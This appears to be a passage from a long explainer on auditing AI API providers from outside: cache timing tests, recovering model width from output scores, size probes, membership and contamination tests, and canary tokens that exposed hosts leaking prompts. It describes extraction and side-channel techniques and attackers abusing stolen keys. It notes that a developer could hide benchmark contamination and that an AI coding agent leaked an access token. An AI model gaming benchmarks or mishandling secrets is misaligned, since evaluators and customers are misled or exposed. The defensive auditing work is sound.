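A customer could also try to reward providers in a way that makes cheating pointless. Cao, Wang and colleagues, in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*, model a customer who sends T queries, one after another, to several competing providers. Each provider can secretly use a cheaper model or add meaningless tokens, and chooses from a continuous range of strategies. The researchers proved that there is a mechanism (a set of rules for distributing queries and payments) under which honesty is close to the best strategy. The most that a provider could gain by deviating over all T queries grows no faster than

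T^(1 − ε) × log T, for any chosen ε between 0 and 1/2

The limit on the total possible gain grows more slowly than the number of queries, T, so the possible gain per query approaches zero, but it can do so slowly. With ε = 0.25, going from 10,000 queries to 100 million lowers the limit per query by a factor of only five. The customer's guaranteed benefit is roughly what the second-best provider would offer, and Cao and colleagues proved that no mechanism can guarantee a benefit that grows faster. They tested their mechanism in simulations based on real API settings. It offers little to a customer who sends a few hundred queries or has only one provider to choose from.

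### Detecting a cache from response times

The count of cached tokens affects the price, and it can also reveal whether the server is reusing results from another customer's prompt. When a model reads a prompt, the server computes intermediate results for every token. With prompt caching, it keeps these results for a while and reuses them if another prompt begins with the same text, so the first token of the answer arrives sooner. If all customers share a cache, a fast reply can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

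Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. Their prompts were 5,000 random letters, so no other customer would have sent the same text. They timed how long the first token took to arrive for new prompts and for repeated ones. For each repeated prompt, they sent it up to 25 times from one account, then timed another request with the same beginning. They collected 250 timings of each kind in random order, so that changes in server load or network speed would affect both equally.

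The null hypothesis is that both sets of times have the same distribution. A one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures how far the repeated prompts are ahead:

D = largest value over all times t of [F_repeated(t) − F_fresh(t)]

where F(t) is the share of first tokens that arrive within t seconds. If 70% of repeated prompts get a reply within 0.1 seconds and only 20% of fresh ones do, D is at least 0.5. Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10^−8, and lower still when they ran several versions of a test. With 250 times on each side, this means D has to be at least about 0.27. A test with 25 repeats of each prompt used 34 million input tokens and cost between $1.69 and $8.44 for the chat models.

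They went through four stages, and a provider reached the next one only if they had detected caching in the one before:

1. The same user sends an identical prompt.
2. The same user sends a prompt that shares the first 95% and ends differently.
3. Another user in the same organisation sends the prompt with the different ending.
4. A user in another organisation sends it.

Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of these shared a cache between unrelated customers: Azure, DeepInfra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for a model that turns text into numbers for searching. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku each shared a cache only between users in the same organisation. This matches both companies' documentation, which is some evidence that the test measures the right thing. Gu and colleagues informed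 the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

A negative result is less informative. DeepSeek's replies listed cached tokens, so its cache was working, but the response times showed no difference. Detection also became much harder for prompts well below 1,000 tokens.

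### Why a shared cache is not yet a privacy breach

An attacker can learn from a shared cache only by guessing how another customer's prompt begins. Gu and colleagues tried to recover unknown prompts one token at a time but failed, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token and each attempt added their own guess to the cache, which spoiled later measurements. They did not rule out better attacks, especially on standard forms in which only a name or a diagnosis changes. Their results show that information could leak, but not that anyone had obtained another customer's text. Timing also cannot show whether a host stores prompts for other purposes.

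A marketplace can cause its customers to share a cache even when the host separates caches by customer. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter, with 250 pairs of requests in each arrangement. All three hosts kept customers' caches separate when used directly. OpenRouter by default sends its customers' requests under its own account, so a host treats them all as one organisation. With this default, *CacheProbe* detected sharing between OpenRouter customers at all three hosts. When customers supplied their own keys for the host, the caches were separate again.

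The evidence of cache sharing differs between the hosts. At Fireworks, the difference in response times was far beyond chance. At Groq, the times were inconclusive, but the replies listed cached tokens in every case where sharing was possible. In one direct test there, cached prompts were slower than fresh ones, so an auditor who relied on timing alone could easily have misread the result. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests showed cached tokens, below Fahey's 50% threshold. Even so, chance matches are very unlikely, because the shared text was thousands of random letters.

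Fahey writes that an attacker could use this to reconstruct other customers' prompts. He cites Gu and colleagues for the method, but they had reported failing to reconstruct prompts. He informed OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see his code, but did not reply after he gave it access.

### What the cache revealed about an embedding model

Timing can also reveal a model's architecture. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OpenAI had not disclosed whether the model was an encoder, in which every token's intermediate results depend on the whole text, or a decoder, in which they depend only on the text up to that token. If only the last word of a text changes, the server can reuse the results for the earlier words with a decoder but not with an encoder, where those results change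 too.

Gu and colleagues found that the OpenAI embedding model answered faster when a prompt began the same way as an earlier one but ended differently. The embedding changed with the ending, so the server was not returning a stored answer. Assuming the model is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, they concluded that it is a decoder. When the same prompt was repeated, the embeddings in fast replies also differed from those in most normal-speed replies, by about 0.0001 or less in each number. They suggest that OpenAI may have stored the cached results at lower precision, but they could not confirm this from outside.

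## Inferring a hidden model's size and training data

Response times gave away one fact about the architecture of OpenAI's embedding model. The scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens can reveal another, the model's width. Width is the number of values in the model's hidden state, its internal summary of the text so far. The last layer turns the hidden state into one score per token:

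scores = W × hidden state

W is a fixed matrix of parameters with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each value in the hidden state. Meta's original LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, but their hidden states have only 4,096 to 8,192 values. Each model therefore computes all 32,000 scores for a prompt from a much shorter list of numbers, and an outsider who sees enough scores can work out the list's length.

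### Reading the width from output scores

Suppose a model has a width of 2 and a vocabulary of four tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Three prompts might give these results:

| Prompt | Hidden state | Scores for the four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

An outsider sees only the scores. The scores for C are twice those for A minus those for B, and the scores for any further prompt will also be some combination of those for A and B. The rank of a set of score lists is the smallest number of lists from which all the others can be formed by combining them. Here the rank is 2, the same as the width. If the four scores were unrelated, the rank could rise to 4. For a real model, the rank rises with each new prompt until it reaches the width and then stops.

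Real scores contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of others. The auditor instead measures how much each extra dimension contributes and looks for a sharp drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on six open-weight models of known width in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), and their width estimates were off by at most one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because the model in effect uses only 757 of its dimensions.

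Commercial interfaces return log-probabilities instead of scores, and only for the few most likely tokens. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) proved in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that probabilities are subject to the same restriction as scores. In early 2024, some interfaces also let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. Customers could use this setting together with the log-probabilities to reconstruct the missing values.

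With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues measured the width of five of its models:

| Model | Width | Cost of queries |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the matrix W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. They saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it.

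Finlayson and colleagues had no such confirmation. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 score lists from GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $1,000, and the drop came between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and about 500 corrupted replies would explain the difference. The guess is plausible but uncertain, since babbage-002's confirmed width of 1,536 is not a power of two.

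OpenAI and Google have since restricted their interfaces to block the method or make it more expensive. A company could also disguise a model's width by adding small random dimensions. Carlini and colleagues did this to GPT-2 Small, making it look 1,024 wide with little effect on its answers.

If an interface still exposes enough scores, auditors can also use them to help explain a change in a model. Two models of the same width almost never produce the same set of possible score lists, so the set identifies the model. Finlayson and colleagues showed this with training checkpoints of a small open-weight model, where outputs fitted the set for the checkpoint that produced them but not the sets for the checkpoints just before and after it. If a service's scores change but still fit the old set, the last layer is probably unchanged, and the company may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained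 only other layers. If the scores no longer fit, the last layer has changed.

Width alone does not determine the number of parameters, because models also differ in depth. By a common rule of thumb, a standard transformer has about 12 × layers × width² parameters, excluding those for its vocabulary. At a width of 4,096, that is 6.4 billion parameters with 32 layers and 12.9 billion with 64. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, can have many times more at the same width. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggested that GPT-3.5 Turbo has about 7 billion active parameters and did not estimate the total.

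### Estimating size from price, speed and knowledge

Larger models cost more to run and usually generate text more slowly, so analysts have tried to infer size from prices and speeds. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch AI guessed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had about 400 billion parameters. It generated about 60 tokens a second and cost $15 per million output tokens. But a very efficient host could have served the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without a loss. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* gives GPT-4's reported size as 1.8 trillion parameters. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much lower partly because it assumed that Anthropic charged a large markup.

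What a model knows does not depend on the seller's margin. A model has to store an obscure fact, such as the founding year of a small museum, because it cannot work it out. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity and put them to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li used this relationship in reverse to estimate the size of closed models:

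log₁₀(parameters) = (score − intercept) / slope

Two findings support the idea. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number active for each token. Newer open-weight models did not score higher than older ones of the same size, so an auditor can use old models to calibrate estimates for new ones.

The individual estimates are much less reliable. Li's first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. In *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Sturgeon and Chan found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. They also found that, although each wrong response counted as −1, the code applied an undisclosed rule that raised any negative total for a difficulty level to zero. This helped small models, which guess wrongly more often, and flattened the line relating score to size, so each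 extra point for a frontier model corresponded to a larger increase in size. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion.

Sturgeon and Chan do not present 1.5 trillion parameters as a reliable estimate either. Li replied that different scoring choices gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and that the method "cannot reliably estimate" the size of closed models. Li's revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and estimates 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That range relies on extrapolation because the largest model used for calibration has 1.6 trillion parameters.

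Refusals also distort the size estimates. The score rises 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters, so a five-point drop halves the estimated size. The estimates are about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the decline to the newer models refusing more often, not to their being smaller.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates size from recall of famous texts instead of obscure facts. Nikolić prompted each model 123,000 times to supply the next word of fragments from 37 works, such as *Hamlet* and the Bible. He assumed that every developer had trained on these works, so that differences in recall mostly reflect size. The paper reports only lower bounds, which held for all 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models in the test but ranged from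 11% to 86% of the true size.

These are the two methods' figures for two closed models:

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound | Li's estimate and 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion (0.7 to 6.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion (0.5 to 5.1), with reasoning on |

The figures are compatible, since both models could have 2 trillion parameters under either method. But Li's central estimate is higher for GPT-4.1, while Nikolić's results suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 is larger. Training a model not to recite books would reduce Nikolić's bound, and training it to admit uncertainty would reduce Li's estimate. Neither method therefore reliably ranks models from different companies or gives their parameter counts.

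### What membership inference needs to know

The face audits could not show whether unbalanced training data had caused the unequal error rates. Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, trained a second model to distinguish a classifier's predictions on its training records from its predictions on other records. They showed that classifiers built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services could reveal whether a record had been used to train them. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, and knowing that someone's record is in such a dataset can reveal something private.

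For language models, the usual measure is the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the text's tokens. If a model gives every token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and at 10% it is 2.30. Models tend to have a lower loss on text they were trained on. But a weather report full of stock phrases may have a low loss in a model that never saw it. To interpret a low loss, an auditor needs the false-positive rate:

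false-positive rate = probability of a loss this low in a model trained without the text

Researchers can measure how training on a text affects a small model by training many copies with and without that text. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that nobody outside the company can do this for a commercial model. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and retraining a large model would cost too much even if they did. Auditors therefore substitute the existing model's loss on other texts that it cannot have seen.

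The most obvious choice of comparison text is text published after the model's training data ends. Suppose an auditor compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from 2023. The newer articles describe events that aren't in the training data, so the model would predict the older articles better even if the developer had left them all out of training. Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which simple methods could tell the two groups apart without using any evidence of training. Once researchers removed such differences between the groups, existing membership tests on large language models mostly stopped working.

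Choosing texts from just before and just after the cut-off date makes the groups more alike. Meeus and colleagues did this with research papers from the months around the February 2023 cut-off of OpenLLaMA, an open-weight model, and simple classifiers could no longer separate the groups. But the cut-off is the date of the newest training data, and the developer may have collected research papers a year earlier. In that case neither group was in the training data, and the test would detect no difference even if the model had trained on thousands of older papers. Recent texts have also had less time to spread across the web, so a model is less likely to have memorised them.

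An author could instead compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text also changes what other people write. In their thought experiment, J.K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer then removes every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model will still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the training data still includes reviews, news stories and fan pages. For the same reason, a model's ability to summarise a book is weak evidence that the developer trained it on the book.

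Similar records can also mislead the test. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often flagged unseen records that closely resembled training records. In their hypothetical example, an auditor presents such a result in court, and the company could discredit it by showing how often the same test flagged similar records the company had never used.

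To judge whether a model was trained on a text, an auditor needs to know how often models trained without that text would still give it a low loss. Even a perfectly matched comparison group does not measure this error rate, because it shows how often one model gives a low loss to other unseen texts. If the text's wording is unusually predictable, the error rate could be high even when the model gives no comparison text a low loss. Zhang and colleagues argue convincingly that a low loss is not proof of training, but it can still be a reason to ask a company for its records. Their argument does not apply to researchers who control the training, since they can measure the error rate directly.

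### Testing whether a model has seen a benchmark's published order

Unlike the text of a news article, the questions in a benchmark can be published in random order. If they are, a model that never saw the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this to test for contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions in the training data.

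The auditor joins all the questions into one text in their published order and finds the log-probability that the model gives to it. The auditor then shuffles the questions m times and does the same for each shuffled version. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles with a higher log-probability than the published order + 1) / (m + 1)

Suppose the published order has a log-probability of −1,204, and one of 19 shuffles scores −1,202 while the other 18 score lower. Then p = (1 + 1) / (19 + 1) = 10%, which is too high to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. If no shuffle had scored higher, p would have been 1/20, or 5%, the lowest value possible with 19 shuffles. A p-value of one in a million would require nearly a million shuffles.

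Oren and colleagues split the benchmark into about 50 blocks of neighbouring questions to reach small p-values with less computing. Within each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the mean difference is above zero. If the differences average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2 / √50 = 0.28 and t is about 2.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.3%.

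The method was checked on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most of them with about 1,000 questions. The method missed all three sets that appeared once in the training data. It detected all seven that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below one in ten billion. In a further experiment, it began to detect some sets when they appeared two to four times.

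Oren and colleagues then tested four open-weight models, including Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, on eight benchmarks. On seven of these, the only notable result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. With no contamination, the chance of at least one p-value that low across the 28 combinations of model and benchmark would be about 3%, and the researchers treat the result as borderline.

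The guarantee fails if the published order was not random. A benchmark may number its questions or place similar ones together, and a model will then assign that order a higher probability even if it was never trained on the benchmark. Oren and colleagues found this problem in the eighth benchmark, MMLU, a collection of exams in many subjects. The test flagged 14 of its files for at least one of two models that should not have been trained on them: GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, and a model trained only on biomedical papers. Without those files, the combined p-values were 0.014 for Llama 2 and 0.011 for Mistral, which the researchers take as a sign of mild contamination but not proof. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the ordering test on chat versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral and reported contamination with several multilingual benchmarks. One of these, XQuAD, asks several questions about each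 passage. If the file keeps those questions together, the low p-value may reflect their shared subject rather than training on the file. Testing a model that cannot have been trained on the benchmark, as Oren and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two explanations.

Access is a bigger obstacle for closed models. The auditor needs the model's probabilities for text the auditor supplies, but most interfaces report probabilities only for text the model writes, if they report any. OpenAI used to report both but stopped reporting them for supplied text in 2023. The test therefore works mainly on open-weight models, which an auditor can run locally.

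A model's benchmark scores may be inflated even if the test result is negative. The test would miss a benchmark that appeared in the training data only once, in a different order, or in paraphrase. It would also miss training on the sources that the benchmark's creators used to write the questions. A developer who wanted to cheat could avoid detection by shuffling the questions before training on them.

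### Random markers in published text

The owner of a text can create the missing comparison by adding a random marker before publication. For example, a news site could draw one code at random from a list of 1,000 and hide it in the page's HTML, where web crawlers may collect it but readers do not see it. The other 999 codes stay unpublished. After a company releases a model, the site's owner ranks all 1,000 codes by their loss. If the model never saw the published code, that code is equally likely to have any rank, so

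false-positive rate ≤ k / number of possible codes

where k is the lowest rank that the owner will accept as evidence. If the published code is among the ten with the lowest loss, the false-positive rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. Zhang and colleagues proved that this limit holds whatever model the company trained and whatever else was in its data. (These markers only leave a trace in a trained model, unlike canary tokens, which alert their owner when someone uses them.)

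The owner must fix the list, the draw and the value of k beforehand and be able to prove it to a sceptical court. The code must also carry no meaning, so that nobody quotes or discusses it. If another site copies the whole page with its HTML, a positive result still shows that the model was trained on the code, but not that the company took it from the owner's site.

The formula limits false alarms but does not measure the test's power. A model may not memorise a string that appears only once in its training data, and a company's software may remove hidden text or repeated passages before training. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the company did not use the page. Ranking the codes also requires the probability that the model assigns to supplied text, so it faces the same obstacle as the ordering test. Adding a marker cannot help with articles that a company has already collected.

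A watermark spreads the marker through the text. The owner uses a secret random key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and writes with slightly more green ones. A model trained on the text may also favour green words, which the owner can test by counting them in its answers. The test needs no log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such training with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text had the watermark. Few publishers supply close to 5% of a large language model's training data, but one might supply that share of a small fine-tuning dataset.

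### Verbatim recall

Copyright lawsuits have mostly relied on simpler evidence, in which the model reproduces a long passage word for word. In its case against OpenAI, the New York Times showed that ChatGPT, given the opening of a Times article, could continue it with the exact words that followed. An auditor can run the same test using only the text that the interface returns.

Zhang and colleagues estimate the chance of a coincidence as roughly

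number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If a passage is 50 tokens long and the writer could plausibly have chosen between two words at each point, there are 2^50, or about 10^15, possible passages. An auditor who tries 10,000 prompts has about a one in 100 billion chance of getting the right one by luck. This is only a rough guide, because real continuations are not equally likely, but it shows why the length of the passage matters. The test also works only if the prompt doesn't give the answer away, since continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" is not evidence of what a model was trained on.

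Recall of a distinctive passage is strong evidence that the model trained on that text, but the words may have come from a quotation, a review or a pirated copy. One recalled paragraph also doesn't show that the developer used the whole book. Works as famous as the ones in Nikolić's test are copied and quoted so widely online that recall is little evidence of where a developer got them.

A failure to recall a passage is much less informative than a success. Models mainly memorise texts that appear many times in their training data, and companies can filter their answers or train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text. An author whose essay appeared on only one website may get no match from a model that trained on it.

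Mistakes can act as accidental markers. Li measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions about rare facts. If both give the same wrong founding year for an obscure university, they may share parameters or training data, because there are many possible wrong years. By this measure, each GPT-5 release that Li compared with its predecessor looked like a newly trained model rather than a light revision. But these errors are not random draws, so the formula for markers does not apply. Two separately trained models could also have learned the same wrong year from one web page.

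## Planting traceable secrets to see who reads prompts

Customers send hosts source code, contracts and sometimes passwords, and the reply does not show what the host does with them afterwards. Timing tests can detect a cache, but not longer storage. Many hosts promise zero data retention (ZDR), meaning they do not routinely store prompts and responses after processing a request. OpenRouter's customers can restrict a request to endpoints that make this promise. Opting out of training protects them less, because that setting excludes hosts that train on prompts but not hosts that keep them (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026).

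An auditor can test a ZDR promise with canary tokens, which are unique fake secrets that alert their owner when someone uses them. From July to November 2026, HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos put these tokens into about two million prompts to widely used AI services. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three hosts, thefts of prompts, and services that ignored ZDR settings.

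### How a planted secret raises an alarm

According to *Dragos*, a German account of the study (Cornelißen, 2026), the prompts contained web addresses, hostnames, passwords and keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The AWS keys worked but belonged to empty accounts, so a thief could not take anything with them. The auditor records which secret went into which prompt, then waits for someone to use one.

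| Secret | What raises the alarm | Possible cause other than theft |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | A person or program opens the page | A link scanner, a model's search tool, a chat program making a preview |
| Hostname | A computer looks up the name | An automatic security check |
| Password | Someone tries to log in to a test server | A security team checking whether the password is real |
| AWS key | Someone sends AWS a command with the key | A program checking whether a leaked key still works |

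An alarm also shows when and from which internet address someone used the secret, and sometimes what they did next. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an unrelated case in which decoy servers offered fake AWS keys to anyone who looked for them. Over six days, an attacker took 53 keys and tried to run Amazon's cheapest language model within ten seconds of each theft. One attempt came from a machine that had never contacted the decoys, so the address in an alarm may not belong to the machine that took the secret.

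### Tracing a secret back to one host

An auditor who puts a different secret in every prompt, such as a fake password, can trace any use of it to a single request, including its date, its endpoint and whether it carried a zero-data-retention (ZDR) flag. If the auditor sent the same password to ten hosts, any of them could have leaked it.

No one could realistically guess a planted secret. If each secret contains 20 random letters and digits, there are about 10^31 possibilities, so someone who made a billion guesses would have less than one chance in a thousand trillion of hitting any of two million secrets. The auditor's own records could still leak. To check for this, the auditor can create some secrets and never send them, because if someone uses one of those, the leak is on the auditor's side.

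The secret identifies the request but not the company that leaked it, because every company that passes a request along can read the whole prompt and the response. Comparing routes narrows down the source. If someone uses secrets sent through a marketplace to host A, but nobody uses those sent through the same marketplace to host B, the marketplace is an unlikely source. If someone also uses secrets sent directly to host A, the leak is at A or at a company that A passes requests to.

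Companies behind the host are difficult to audit because the auditor may not know they exist. Cornelißen reports that one router secretly sent some of its traffic to a resale marketplace. In another case, a Chinese AI lab's system opened addresses from prompts that the researchers had sent to US companies reselling the lab's models. An auditor who tested only one of those resellers might have accused it of reading the prompts when it had passed them on. The Dragos researchers concluded that a privacy flag binds only the first company to receive the request.

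### Break-ins at three or more hosts

Dragos found signs that attackers had got into at least three hosts, the earliest in mid-July. None of the three knew until the researchers told them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that, in the largest case, attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the attackers tested some of them within hours.

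The stolen requests also included some that the host had rejected before any model ran. These requests never reached the model or a supplier behind the host, which is strong evidence that someone copied them at or before the host's entry point. A leak limited to saved model outputs could not explain the theft.

The attackers' use of the keys makes an innocent explanation implausible. They sent AWS tens of thousands of commands to list stored files, search for more credentials, and try to create new users and switch on paid AI models. A program that only checks whether a leaked key works would not need to do all this. On 1 November the attackers began using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for breaking into computer systems. Its requests contained identifying names that were not on any public list of warning signs, so Dragos published them to let others watch for them.

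At the other two hosts, some of the stolen requests carried ZDR flags. An attacker inside a host's systems can copy a prompt while the host is processing it and keep the copy after the host deletes its own, so these thefts don't show that either host broke its promise.

Dragos says the attackers almost certainly took real customers' prompts too, since the hosts processed them alongside the planted ones. This is an inference, because the alarms cover only the planted secrets. The inference is convincing for the largest case, in which the attackers took everything Dragos sent for a time and had no obvious way to tell its requests from other customers'.

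### Sellers who read their own logs

On some marketplaces, anyone with access to a model can resell it, and each request goes to the cheapest seller. Dragos found sellers who offered low prices, turned on request logging and waited for secrets to arrive. They seemed to be private individuals on home internet connections. They opened the planted addresses in a browser and typed the planted passwords by hand, trying to log in to the researchers' test servers with full administrator rights.

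The seller could read the prompt without breaking in, since it has to receive the prompt to pass it on. Keeping a log may be legitimate, for example to investigate failed requests, but trying a customer's password on the customer's server is not. Unlike answers from a substituted model, a manual login attempt is direct evidence of what the person making it intended, though it is little evidence of whether the marketplace knew.

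Dragos did not name the marketplace or say it belonged to OpenRouter. Dragos advises customers to avoid such marketplaces, partly because some of the cheap capacity on them runs on stolen keys.

### Addresses opened despite a ZDR flag

The Chinese lab's system opened addresses from more than half of the prompts that the researchers sent to its models. For requests marked "no data collection" or "zero data retention" (ZDR), the share was about two-thirds, so the flags gave no visible protection. Flagged requests may have taken different routes, so their higher share does not mean that flagging a request attracted attention.

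Zero data retention (ZDR) still allows a host to read a prompt while answering it, and a model with a search tool may open an address because the prompt mentions it, so a visit soon after the request is not evidence of retention. A visit days later means that somebody stored at least the address.

| Observation | Delay after the request |
|---|---|
| Attackers tested some AWS keys from the largest break-in | Within hours |
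| Someone opened test links sent to MiniMax models | 40 to 130 hours |
| A link turned up in a company chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service | 24 days |
| A large US provider opened an address sent once to its search endpoint | More than two months |

The MiniMax figures come from 송 (2026), *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* ("OpenRouter removes ZDR label over signs that third parties read MiniMax prompts"). OpenRouter told customers by email that outsiders might have read their prompts to language models from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, and the models' replies.

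Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes of its appearing in the Feishu chat, which suggests that people saw it. The US provider's late visit could have been a search engine working through stored addresses. Storing the address for two months would still mean retaining part of the prompt, but whether that broke a promise depends on the search service's terms.

### MiniMax's explanation

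Dragos did not name the Chinese lab in its published findings. On 26 November, however, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Dragos had identified MiniMax as the company whose cloud systems exposed users' confidential data, including data from users who had opted out of retention.

MiniMax had published its own account two days earlier. It said a security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. OpenRouter had identified some of these requests as ZDR. MiniMax said the system had recorded only web and internet addresses, and that the company had found no sign in the requests it checked that outsiders had obtained prompts or responses.

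Companies do scan links for malicious pages, so this explanation is plausible. It also concedes part of the accusation, because an address in a security log is a stored piece of the customer's prompt. For a private link that gives access to a document, that piece may be the most sensitive one. But a visit to a planted page would look much the same if MiniMax had kept the whole prompt or if a thief had taken it. Other evidence could separate these explanations:

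| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Automatic scanning | One program, on machines that MiniMax controls, visits web addresses but never tries the keys or passwords |
| Retention of whole prompts | Someone uses information from elsewhere in the prompt long after the request |
| Theft by an outsider | Someone tries the keys or passwords from an unrelated network |
| Reading by staff | Several people's devices open the same link within minutes |

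More than one explanation can be true. If the link in the Feishu chat was one that MiniMax's system had logged, a security analyst may have posted it to ask colleagues whether it was dangerous. The system would then have collected the customer's private link automatically, but employees would still have seen it.

An auditor could split a secret in two to test the claim that the system stored only links. The prompt would contain a link to a locked page in one paragraph and the page's password, written as an ordinary phrase, in another. A link scanner would reach the locked page and stop. Anyone who entered the password must have had more of the prompt than the link.

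MiniMax's internal records would be even better evidence. They could show which program made each visit, who could read the logs and whether any other system kept the prompts. MiniMax says it has deleted the recorded addresses from its logs and disabled the scanning on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. The deletion protects the customers, but unless MiniMax kept a copy for investigators, nobody can now compare those logs with Dragos's alarms.

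### Why an unused secret proves little

A used secret shows that some person or program obtained it from the prompt. If nobody uses the secret, the host may still have kept the prompt. It may store every prompt without looking at any of them, or an employee may read one and ignore the password. A careful thief may also suspect a trap, especially now that Dragos has publicised the method.

A made-up example shows how little an auditor learns from silence. Suppose half of all hosts secretly keep prompts, and one in ten of those would set off an alarm during an audit. After an audit without an alarm, the probability that a host keeps prompts is

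(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 47%

so it has fallen by only three percentage points. Sending more prompts does not help much if the host never uses what it stores. After 300 unused secrets, the host may still have kept all 300 prompts.

Activity can also first appear weeks after a secret is sent. A secret sent in early November had been out for less than three weeks when Dragos published its results on 19 November, and some of the delays it had observed were longer than that. The reported cases are therefore a minimum, even among the services tested.

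### What OpenRouter and the hosts did

On 22 November OpenRouter published *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). By then it had removed three hosts, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints and notified all customers who might be affected. The researchers had not flagged all 125 endpoints. OpenRouter withdrew ZDR status from some as a precaution, so the number does not measure how many violated ZDR.

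OpenRouter also said the findings showed no breach of its own systems, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence of that, as it is for any host.

Three hosts published notices about incidents. The table gives their accounts as Cornelißen summarises them:

| Host | Its explanation | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent accidentally published an access token. Someone used it to download stored samples of prompts and search them for credentials | Requests to three models, mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July |
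| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections and could read requests during processing | Requests to DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 through OpenRouter, 21 October to 8 November |
| Novita | A routing fault sent some requests to MiniMax's own API, where others may have read or stored them | Some requests to MiniMax models, with no dates given |

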